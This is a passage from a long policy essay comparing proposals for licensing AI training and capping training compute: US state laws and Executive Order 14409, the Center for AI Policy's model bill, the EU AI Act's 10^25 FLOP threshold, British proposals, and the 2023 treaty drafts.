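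The states disagree most about whether developers must hire independent evaluators. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring this but dropped it before the final text. California's SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether they used an independent evaluator. Illinois made independent evaluation compulsory. CSIS concludes that states have rejected the strictest proposals and passed the ones that resemble what companies already do.

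SB 53 and the RAISE Act would help less with a cap than Biden's order would have, because they put duties only on developers and so would not produce a list of data centres or of who rents them. The plans that developers publish explain how they manage risk, which an enforcer of a cap does not need to know. In December 2025 Trump set up a task force to challenge the state laws in court, and his administration has asked Congress to override them.

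### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration became more interested in oversight after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said officials were considering a process by which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed on 2 June was much milder.

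Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs security agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

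The order sets no compute threshold and does not require anyone to report training runs or data centres. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers could decline to take part, that the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

Within four weeks, the government had nevertheless restricted the models of two leading companies. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order used export controls, the laws that restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. In a statement reposted by the programmer Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said that the ban covered its own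 foreign employees and that it had to switch the models off for everyone to comply. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, reports that OpenAI did so under pressure and did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the Anthropic shutdown lasted 19 days and the restricted period for GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks.

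### A licence in practice?

Critics with very different politics concluded that the United States now licenses AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a think-tank essay published on the day of OpenAI's announcement, calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

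The newsletter writer Bharath Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory. The government helps choose who gets early access, so a developer that takes part gains an advantage over its competitors. The test is classified, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Developers could ignore the framework because nothing forces them to use it, but Reddy thinks this is unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

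Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order creates no compulsory licence and that the president could not lawfully create one without a new law from Congress or an existing law that gives him the power. It adds that courts would quickly block an attempt without that backing. This seems right about the order, but export controls are an existing power, and the government used them ten days after Trump signed the order. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an October commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the vice chair of the White House's AI task force expects to use them again against any company that does not "cooperate".

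The treatment of GPT-5.6 resembled a release licence with conditions, since the government decided who could use the model before the public could. The Anthropic order resembled the withdrawal of a licence. But a licensing law would normally specify what companies must prove, how long a decision may take and how they can appeal. De Mooy, a policy consultant, argues that the government could keep its tests classified and still publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it has long done with export controls on encryption and computer hardware.

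The Trump administration finished its AI framework in early August without giving details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had still not published the framework when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. Conner asks, among other things, whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, another country could not test an American model for itself.

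Even on its strictest reading, the framework would not cap training compute. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6 when the government restricted it, and nobody can measure a model's hacking ability until the model exists. Biden's abandoned reporting requirement would have given officials advance notice of training runs but no power over them. Trump's officials have found ways to hold back a finished model, but they have no system for learning what companies plan to train.

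The latest federal measure, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary but mentions training. Six technology companies signed it on 29 September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised to monitor models during training and deployment, prevent them from hacking into other systems, and hire an independent auditor. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI risks around the beginning of February 2027.

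## How would the Center for AI Policy's model bill have worked?

The most detailed American plan for licensing AI training came from the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington organisation. On 9 April 2024, a week before Romney's group sent its letter, the Center published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. It was a model bill, a complete draft law that a private group offers to legislators, and no member of Congress was sponsoring it. The Center wanted developers of the most advanced models to get a permit before training them, an earlier check than the pre-release examination by officials that Romney's group proposed.

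Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, argued in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that private companies "lack the right incentives" to deal fully with the risk. A month earlier, the Center's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) had presented the bill as corresponding to the fourth of the "lines of effort" in a broader action plan by Gladstone AI, which had consulted more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI laboratories. The Center praised the plan but did not agree with every suggestion in it.

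### The agency and its tiers

The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *RTFB* (Zvi, 2024), the agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI laboratory in the past three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base pay for many posts. It would need those salaries because the conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the people who know how companies train these models.

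The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems in the "low-concern" tier would be subject to no requirements. At first, this tier would include any system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP, which 1,600 H100s can do in a week. Some treaty drafts use 10^24 FLOP as a ceiling, and it is a hundredth of the threshold that Biden and Romney's group used. The 2025 models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took an estimated four and five times 10^24 FLOP, respectively. Zvi thought the bill's threshold was too low.

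The bill would have classed a system trained with 10^24 FLOP or more as "medium-concern" unless it belonged in a higher tier. The developer would have had to register the training run and test the model every month.

The bill would have required permits for "high-concern" AI systems. Regardless of the compute used, this tier would have included any system with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk. It would also have included any system at or very near the frontier of AI development, because nobody yet fully understands the threats from such systems. The leading developers would therefore always have needed permits, however harmless their latest model looked.

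The bill leaves most details of the "extremely high-concern" tier to the agency, which would have 12 months to define it and 30 months to write the requirements for deployment. The agency would consider whether a system's design is fundamentally safe and whether there is mathematical proof of its alignment. It would also consider whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, copy itself, or speed up science enough to endanger national security. Zvi doubts that any system powerful enough for this tier could meet these tests, so he reads it as a ban until safety methods improve. This is the closest the permit system comes to a cap, but the limit would depend on what a model can do, not on its training compute, and a developer with a convincing proof could in principle get a permit.

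### From registration to a permit

Suppose a company plans to run 1,600 H100s for ten weeks, using about 10^25 FLOP, to train a model well behind the frontier. Before it starts, it must register a plan that states who is training the model, the most compute they will use, the model's purpose, and where the training will happen, including any cloud service. The company must also give the model's final benchmark scores, which Zvi considers odd because an untrained model has none. It can then begin training without anyone's approval.

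Each month it runs a set of officially chosen tests. After one month the model's best score is 55%, and after two months it is 82%. The company must stop training once the model reaches 80% on any of the benchmarks, and it must tell the agency. It has more than a week of training left, but its model now counts as high-concern. The bill has four permits for such systems:

- A hardware permit covers one particular collection of chips. An owner who substantially adds to or changes the collection must apply again.
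- A training permit covers one system with the features the developer declared in advance. Adding a feature requires a new permit, though Zvi could not tell what counts as a feature.
- A model-weights permit allows someone to possess one particular set of weights.
- A deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specific group of users. A substantial change to either requires a new permit.

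ControlAI, an advocacy group, would propose three licences later that year.

To finish the run, the company would need a training permit, and probably also permits for its chips and its half-trained model. Three human officials called "AI Judges" would decide on each application with the help of private technical evaluators. The agency would pick the judges at random and aim for a decision within 60 days, though the bill allows for it having too few staff to meet that deadline. While the company waited, chips worth about $50 million could not be used on this model. The judges could approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for changes. A company that lost could go to an appeal board, which could reconsider the case from scratch, and then to the courts.

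The judges would score each application. For a training permit, they would look at:

- the highest capabilities the developer intends and why these are safe
- its theory of how the capabilities will develop
- its plan for departures from that theory, including a complete halt
- its compute budget and schedule
- its protection against intruders and against the model escaping during training
- its plan for who in the company and the government will learn what, and when

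Examiners would also score the applicant's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". The company in the example would score poorly if it had not expected its model to reach 80%. That seems right, because examiners should scrutinize most closely a developer whose model has just surprised it.

An approval could come with conditions such as outside audits, attempts to break into the company's systems, insurance or "compute usage limits". For example, the judges could let the company finish its run at 10^25 FLOP and go no further. That would work like a cap on one company, set after the judges reviewed its evidence.

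Monthly testing would work less well for a company with more chips. With 16,000 H100s, the same run would finish in a week, before the first monthly test. A test after every 10^24 FLOP, for example, would apply equally to developers with slow and fast clusters.

The penalties also create bad incentives. Training a model after the judges refuse a permit is a felony, with 10 to 25 years in prison for those responsible. Using or improving a frontier model without ever asking for a permit is a misdemeanour, with six months to a year. A company that expects a refusal therefore faces a lighter penalty if it never applies. Deliberately lowering a benchmark score to escape scrutiny is also a misdemeanour, although the bill depends on honest scores to determine which registered models need permits. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks lowering scores this way should be a felony.

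### The short form and open models

Developers of specialised systems could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Zvi objects that the agency should look at what a model can do, regardless of how its owner uses it. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Zvi's request, agrees and gives the hypothetical example of a powerful model trained only to predict supply and demand. The best way to do that may be to forecast events across the whole world, which is a very broad capability.

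Open models would struggle to get a deployment permit. The judges would ask whether the developer could trace the system's use, stop people from modifying it dangerously, and shut it down. Nobody can do these things after publishing the weights. The bill requires the judges to weigh the benefits of open development and forbids automatic refusals, but Zvi Mowshowitz does not see how an open high-concern model could get a permit. The tiers in the Romney group's framework, published a week later, offered low-risk open models a clearer route.

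### Chips and emergencies

The bill would also create a system to track high-performance AI hardware, though Zvi wanted it to specify which chips count. Applicants for a hardware permit would have to show how they check their customers' identities and protect the chips and systems from theft and hacking. Through tracking and registration, officials would learn where the chips are and how much compute each developer plans to use, at a much lower threshold than under Biden's reporting rules. Robins worried that a developer could escape the system by training a model across many scattered computers instead of one large stock of specialised chips. Zvi expected this to remain too inefficient for dangerous models for some time.

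If AI threatened national security, the president could declare an emergency for up to a year, and Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a "general moratorium", which would be a temporary national cap if it covered training.

Zvi dislikes states of emergency, but he asks what critics think the president should do about an imminent threat from an AI system. He argues that without a law, the government would probably act anyway and call it something else. The Trump administration's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 supports this argument.

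### Would the permits be constitutional?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the bill an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward, and American courts are very reluctant to accept one. Duffield's objection assumes that training or releasing a model is speech. Zvi replied that Cato's people "cry wolf all the time", which may be true but does not answer the legal point.

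*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal paper about licences to train and release AI models in general, gives a better answer. Aaron Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms and the text people produce with it, but not the weights. The closest precedent is a case from the 1990s, in which a district court agreed with an academic that requiring an arms-export licence for his encryption software restrained his speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version written for machines. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the law remains unsettled.

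Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow a licensing requirement even if models are speech. They distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as classifying AI research as secret, from an administrative one, in which an applicant goes through a procedure with legal safeguards. The government has to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to justify a classic restraint, while an administrative restraint faces an easier test.

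The Center's bill has some of these safeguards, including published criteria, a target date and two levels of appeal. It is weaker in letting the judges miss the target date and mark an applicant down for its reputation. Courts tend to distrust speech permits that leave officials this much latitude. Given the safeguards, Duffield's word "abjectly" goes too far, but a company might still win a case against particular clauses.

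Mark and Scher expect more trouble from administrative law. An agency needs clear authority from Congress for such large powers, and its rule-making may be too slow for AI. The Center's drafters tried to solve both problems. One paragraph of the bill expressly gives the agency authority to make policy judgments about AI safety, and another lets urgent rules take effect without the usual wait for congressional review.

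Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, cited these clauses when he called the bill the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" of his career. Part of his complaint is hard to answer, because if Congress rejected a rule, the agency could issue nearly the same one again by changing one important threshold or penalty by 20%. Zvi agreed that this clause should be removed. He defended most of the others, partly because he doubts that Congress could keep up with AI if it had to settle each detail itself.

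### How much should the judges decide?

Zvi supports most of the bill's aims but objects to its scoring system. He points out that a company could meet every stated requirement and still be turned down, because the judges also score its resources, reputation and willingness to carry out its plans. A government could use this to refuse Elon Musk a permit or to keep out newcomers. A company would also struggle to know, before spending a fortune on chips, what score it needed. Zvi would prefer the bill to rely more on fixed requirements and less on points.

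But he does not think fixed rules would be enough either, because a determined company could follow every rule and still do something reckless. Fixed rules alone could stop such a company only if they were much stricter for everyone. Robins worried less about abuse than about neglect, because the agency would depend so much on officials who believe in its purpose.

Events in 2026 make the bill look better on this point. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", even though no licensing law had passed. Under the Center's bill, companies would at least have known the criteria and could have appealed.

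The judges' discretion would also make the system a weaker basis for a treaty, because another country could not easily check whether three judges had been right to give an American company a good mark for its reputation.

### Other countries

A commenter on the copy of *RTFB* on the forum LessWrong complained that the bill was written as if America were the only place with real computers. The commenter argued that America needs a global agreement if AI might kill everyone, and otherwise probably does not need the agency. They wanted staff at every American consulate to work towards such an agreement, and warned that dangerous research banned in one country tends to move to another.

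This paragraph relies on Zvi Mowshowitz's long account of the bill, not on the bill's text. The account describes no provision for diplomacy or for models that foreign companies train abroad. The main reference to other countries is in the criteria for a deployment permit, under which a developer should have a plan to prevent people from using, accessing or reverse-engineering its model in places "that lack adequate AI safety legislation". This criterion covers American AI that might end up abroad, but not AI that other countries might build themselves.

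The clause could still have affected foreign governments. The agency would have had to judge which countries' laws were adequate, and some governments might have passed similar laws to keep their access to American models. China would have had less to lose because it has strong models of its own. Zvi disliked the clause because he thought a developer with good precautions should be able to serve users anywhere.

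A U.S. agency could have reduced the risk from the most advanced models even without a global agreement or similar laws elsewhere, because American companies were ahead in 2024. The bill covers only one part of Gladstone's plan, so its lack of diplomatic provisions is weak evidence that the Center thought national law was enough.

The Center's bill also contains more of what a government would need to enforce a cap than the senators' proposals or Biden's order. It requires developers to state their maximum compute in advance, provides for tracking chips, and lets officials refuse a training run. If the United States joined a treaty capping training compute, the agency could put the same limit in every training permit. A company might argue in court that the bill entitles it to a decision based on its own evidence, so Congress would be wise to write the limit into the law.

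### The 2025 revision

The Center for AI Policy (2025) published a narrower version, the Responsible AI Act, on 29 April 2025. It would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow AI with limited uses. The company in the earlier example, with 16,000 H100s and a run of 10^26 FLOP, would probably be exempt, because its chips cost about half a billion dollars and a ten-week run uses up only a small part of their working life.

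As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold in FLOP covers more companies, while a fixed threshold in dollars lets developers train increasingly large models without a permit. Another country would also find spending harder to check than chips, especially where a state-owned company gets cheap electricity or subsidised hardware.

The 2025 bill would give independent private auditors much of the role that judges and scores had in the 2024 bill. A developer would need an auditor to confirm that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before granting a deployment permit. The announcement does not mention permits for training. As described, the 2025 bill is closer to the Romney group's review of releases than to the Center's 2024 draft, and would be less useful as a template for a cap on training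 compute.

Private audits reduce the number of experts the government has to hire. They could also make decisions more predictable, if the agency usually accepted a good audit. But an auditor who depends on AI companies for business has a reason to be lenient, so the audits' reliability would depend largely on who chose and paid the auditors and how closely the agency checked their work. The revision would also set minimum security standards for AI data centres and compensate innocent parties for losses caused by the government's use of its emergency powers.

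The FRONTIER Act of 2026 also uses independent audits. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a yearly audit of whether large developers comply with their published safety frameworks. The act also lets the under secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, which would free smaller developers from the rules. A second LessWrong commenter pointed out that under the Center's 2024 bill, the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will but had to justify making them easier to get.

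The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) calls the revised bill ambitious by the standards of Congress, but also "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. The Center offered three smaller proposals for legislators who found the bill too much. It has since run out of money and stopped most of its work, though it still offers to review draft AI bills for free.

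## How did the EU and the UK tie oversight to training compute?

The European Union passed a law in 2024 that bases AI developers' duties on training compute in all 27 member countries. The duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. A developer that crosses this threshold must notify officials and manage the model's risks, but does not need permission to train it. In Britain, the Labour Party called for licences in 2023 and won an election a year later on a milder promise of binding rules. By early December 2026, it had not introduced a bill to keep that promise.

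### A late addition to the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Its draft sorted AI systems by use, so a tool for screening job applicants would have to meet strict rules while a spam filter would not. Sorting by use worked badly for models such as GPT-4, which can do both jobs.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, regardless of how customers used them. France, Germany and Italy objected in November and argued for codes of conduct instead. In December negotiators compromised on two tiers of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model has fairly light duties, such as documenting how it trained the model, and developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier ones.

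The EU used training compute to define its stricter tier, with a threshold that few start-ups were likely to reach. The Commission thought 10^25 FLOP would catch GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini, according to the RAND report *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024). The EU therefore chose to supervise models already in use, while Biden's threshold was above nearly all of them.

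### Crossing 10^25 FLOP

EU law uses training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the tier, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, lists the criteria for this decision, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute.

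The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains why officials want both routes. The most advanced models may pose new risks, and a less advanced model can also be dangerous because many people use it or because of the software that others build around it. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both below the threshold, so a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow them, but the Commission could still move them into the upper tier if they proved capable enough.

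A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Developers plan large runs and set aside compute in advance, so they can usually give notice before training ends, according to the law's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

The company with 16,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP about a week into its ten-week run of 10^26 FLOP. It would know this when it committed to the run, so the EU's two-week notice period would start then. Even if training began that same day, the notice would be due when the run was a fifth complete. Under the American quarterly rule, the company could finish the run before its next email was due.

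Since 2 August 2025, developers in the upper tier have had four further duties, which Smith and colleagues describe:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks.
- Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Developers of open models are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, but they have all of these duties once a model reaches the upper tier. The Act does not require outside evaluators, and CSIS notes that this is as controversial in Europe as in the American states.

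### Arguing with the presumption

A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines require this argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm blog post. The argument would suit a company whose expensive training run had produced a mediocre model, but it would be harder to make early in training, when the company could only forecast the model's capabilities.

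This looks a little like licensing because the developer has to supply the evidence, but a developer that fails to convince the Commission can continue training, subject to the extra duties.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, slightly more than the cost of the 16,000 chips in the example. In early December 2026 these powers were four months old, too new for the EU's courts to have settled their limits.

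None of this lets the Commission refuse a training run. At most, it can keep a finished model off the EU market, and the developer could still sell that model elsewhere. In June 2026, the Trump administration held back American models more abruptly than the Act would let European officials do, though it had no AI licensing law.

### Foreign developers

The Act applies to any company that makes its model available in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Smith and colleagues doubted in 2024 that large American companies would stay out of the EU market permanently. They expected leading laboratories to test their models and report the results to European officials whatever the US government did. They suggested the US government could require companies to send it the same information.

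That suggestion looks better since Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements, because companies must now tell the Commission about large American models that no federal rule requires them to report to Washington.

Companies can also respond by keeping models away from Europe. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece by Elle Smith (2026), cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction. However, Britain has no law on frontier models, so its 7% must have other causes. The four-point gap between the EU and the UK is a better guide to the effect of EU rules, of which the AI Act is only one.

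For releases, this reach gives the Act some of the effect of an international agreement, since an American company that wants European customers has to meet European standards. It has much less effect on training, because a company that withholds a model from Europe can still train it and use it internally or sell it at home. A Chinese developer that serves only Chinese customers can ignore the Act.

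### Turning the notice into a cap

If the EU joined a treaty capping training runs at 10^25 FLOP, every developer that sent the Commission a compute-based notice would be reporting a breach of the cap. The Commission would know early enough to stop the run and would need only a new legal power to do so. Biden's reporting rule would have missed many such runs.

However, the Commission would hear only about models intended for the European market. The AI Act also creates no register of large data centres, so officials would have trouble finding a developer that did not report. If a developer does report, the AI Office can check its compute figure by asking for the model's estimated energy consumption. A developer that understated its compute tenfold would have trouble explaining why the model used so much electricity.

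Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It was still 10^25 in July 2026. Updating the threshold makes sense for a rule aimed at the most advanced models, but if the Commission raised it to 10^26, it would no longer be notified of runs above the cap but below 10^26. A country using the EU's rule to enforce a cap would have to keep the reporting threshold at or below the cap, even as the most advanced models used more compute.

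The EU could also bar from its market any model trained above the cap, wherever it was trained. This would put pressure on companies with many European customers, but it would need a new law and would not affect military models or models that a company keeps for itself.

### Labour's licences

In June 2023, weeks after Altman's Senate testimony, Lucy Powell, the opposition Labour Party's shadow culture secretary, proposed that the British government require developers to get a license before working on advanced AI. She suggested a body at arm's length from ministers, like those for medicines and nuclear power, according to Hardman's Spectator column *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck*.

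Only the nuclear precedent matches a licence to work on advanced AI, because a nuclear operator needs permission before it builds, while medicines regulators license the finished product. Asked in a BBC radio interview how the system would work, Powell replied, "I don't have all the answers to that regulatory framework". She wanted a group of people to draw up the rules quickly with the government. Hardman was unimpressed, but thought it unfair to single Powell out when most MPs knew little about AI.

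The UK's Conservative government preferred to wait. In February 2024 it accepted that highly capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding rules, and floated using training compute together with capability tests to choose which models to cover. But it would legislate only if existing measures were inadequate, ministers had a targeted remedy, and they doubted both that companies would carry out voluntary measures and that existing law could deal with the risk. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election?*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes these conditions and compares the approach to "Manyana". The conditions would be hard to meet before something had gone wrong, because voluntary measures tend to look adequate until then.

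By the election that summer, Labour had dropped the word "licence". It promised in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a phrase that could cover anything from registration to a permit requirement. The advocacy group ControlAI and others kept pressing for licences.

### A flowchart for a national regulator

Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, worked out the kind of detail that Powell lacked. Avin's blueprint *AI Regulation*, from around the second half of 2023, uses a flowchart to follow a developer from the idea of a large model to the day the model becomes public property.

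The compute provider first checks whether the developer is on a sanctions list and blocks it if so. The developer then estimates the model's risk from the capabilities it expects. Low-risk models fall outside the blueprint and under ordinary law. To train a high-risk model, the developer needs permission through a licence from a national regulator or a recognised peer review. Training a very high-risk model is a serious crime, and developers cannot apply for permission.

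Permission for a training run comes in stages. The developer trains the smallest useful version of the model, sends it to outside evaluators and logs it with the regulator. It then scales up in steps, with further evaluation and logging along the way, and must stop if the model shows unexpected dangerous behaviour. Testing in steps avoids a weakness in the Center for AI Policy's monthly tests, since a fast cluster could do a lot of training between them.

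After release, the developer would have exclusive rights to the model for some years, much as a drug company does under a patent. An auditor would then decide whether to let anyone publish it as open source or to hand it to a national body or an international consortium for safekeeping. Avin presents this exclusivity period as a new idea in AI regulation.

Under the blueprint, international experts would agree on a standard way to measure and report training data and compute, and on the safety practices required for high-risk work. Each national regulator would set its own risk thresholds. A treaty cap would also need a standard measure, but the treaty's members would choose the threshold together.

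Avin marks the shared measure, the licensing system, and the ability to detect unlicensed training runs as "not started". The blueprint also leaves out national security uses of AI and conflict between countries that fear falling behind. A treaty would have to deal with both, so the blueprint is a better guide to what a government might do at home than to how it could persuade others to join.

### Britain in late 2026

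Britain learns about frontier models mainly through the AI Security Institute, which tests them with the developers' consent. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie points out that the institute cannot compel a company to cooperate and has no power to act on what it finds. Ritchie, who supports Labour, proposes a regulator that would enforce the testing commitments companies made voluntarily at the Seoul summit in 2024.

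Ritchie takes seriously the objection that companies would tell the institute less if a regulator might use the information against them, and proposes keeping the institute and the regulator separate and limiting what they share. Ritchie also worries that voluntary testing could fail as models get more dangerous, because a company that ignores the institute's warning about a serious risk may face negligence claims.

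In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a "power to stop". According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposed a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend services that could not be made safe. Ministers would decide how much risk the country accepts, and the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence.

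The committee's proposal goes further than the EU's law because it covers training. It is not a licence, since a developer could start a training run without permission and the regulator would need a reason to intervene. But if ministers included a compute cap among their risk limits, the regulator could enforce it. The committee also wants an international convention, though a select committee cannot oblige the government to do any of this.

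The government has moved more slowly. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the announcement contained "no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that humans must keep control of AI and called for an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for the compact, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. It does not mention a limit on training or a bill on frontier models.

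Ministers amended a cybersecurity bill, and commentators disagree about how much power the amendment gives them over AI companies. Elle Smith argues that an AI developer could count as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model, and that the government could then inspect the developer anywhere in the world. Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, complains in *Cyber security* that the amendment only lets the government gather information after an agent has caused an incident. Both could be right if the powers are hard to trigger but broad once triggered, though neither describes a duty to report training runs.

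The amended bill would also limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That is a sensible precaution for data about weaknesses in British hospitals and power stations, but a treaty that included China would need different rules for sharing evidence about training.

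### What other countries could copy

The EU's notification rule is the easiest of these designs to copy. A government needs a threshold, a deadline and a few officials to read the notices. Small countries would find it harder to make foreign developers comply, because developers could skip their markets and lose little. Several small countries could avoid this problem by adopting the EU's threshold and accepting a copy of the notice a developer has already sent to the EU. The developer would have almost no extra work, and each government would have its own record.

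Britain's testing institute would be much harder to copy because it depends on scarce experts and the goodwill of American laboratories. Burnham has instead offered the institute's services to other countries, which could help governments that will never have such a body.

A CSIS comparison of nine frameworks, including the EU's code of practice, six American state bills and a set of voluntary company commitments, found that they agreed developers should write and publish a safety plan, assess risks and reduce them. They disagreed about which models to cover. American bills tend to use higher compute thresholds than the EU and often add cost or revenue tests. An international cap needs every country to use the same threshold.

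## How did the treaty drafts of 2023 turn a national licence into a global cap?

In autumn 2023 Andrea Miotti, of the London AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would set one compute limit for the whole world. Both men worked with the advocacy group ControlAI. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) set out the policy for governments about to meet at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains the legal text, titled the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. That paper lists both men as equal contributors, though *Taking control* credits the treaty to Miotti alone.

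The treaty drafts kept something like a licence, but only for mid-sized models, whose developers would have to satisfy a national regulator. No company or army could train a larger model, whatever safeguards it offered.

### Two thresholds

The treaty has a Danger Threshold, which starts at 10^21 FLOP, and a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24. Under Article II, each state must regulate models between the two, and anyone who develops or uses one must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, each state must prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of a model by its armed forces as well as its companies.

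The company with 16,000 H100s would cross the upper threshold about 17 hours into its ten-week run. A single H100, which costs roughly $30,000 at the price in MIRI's estimate, would reach the lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP in under twelve days, so a university laboratory with one chip could be subject to regulation. The Center for AI Policy's model bill would start requiring registration at 10^24 FLOP, where the treaty's ban begins.

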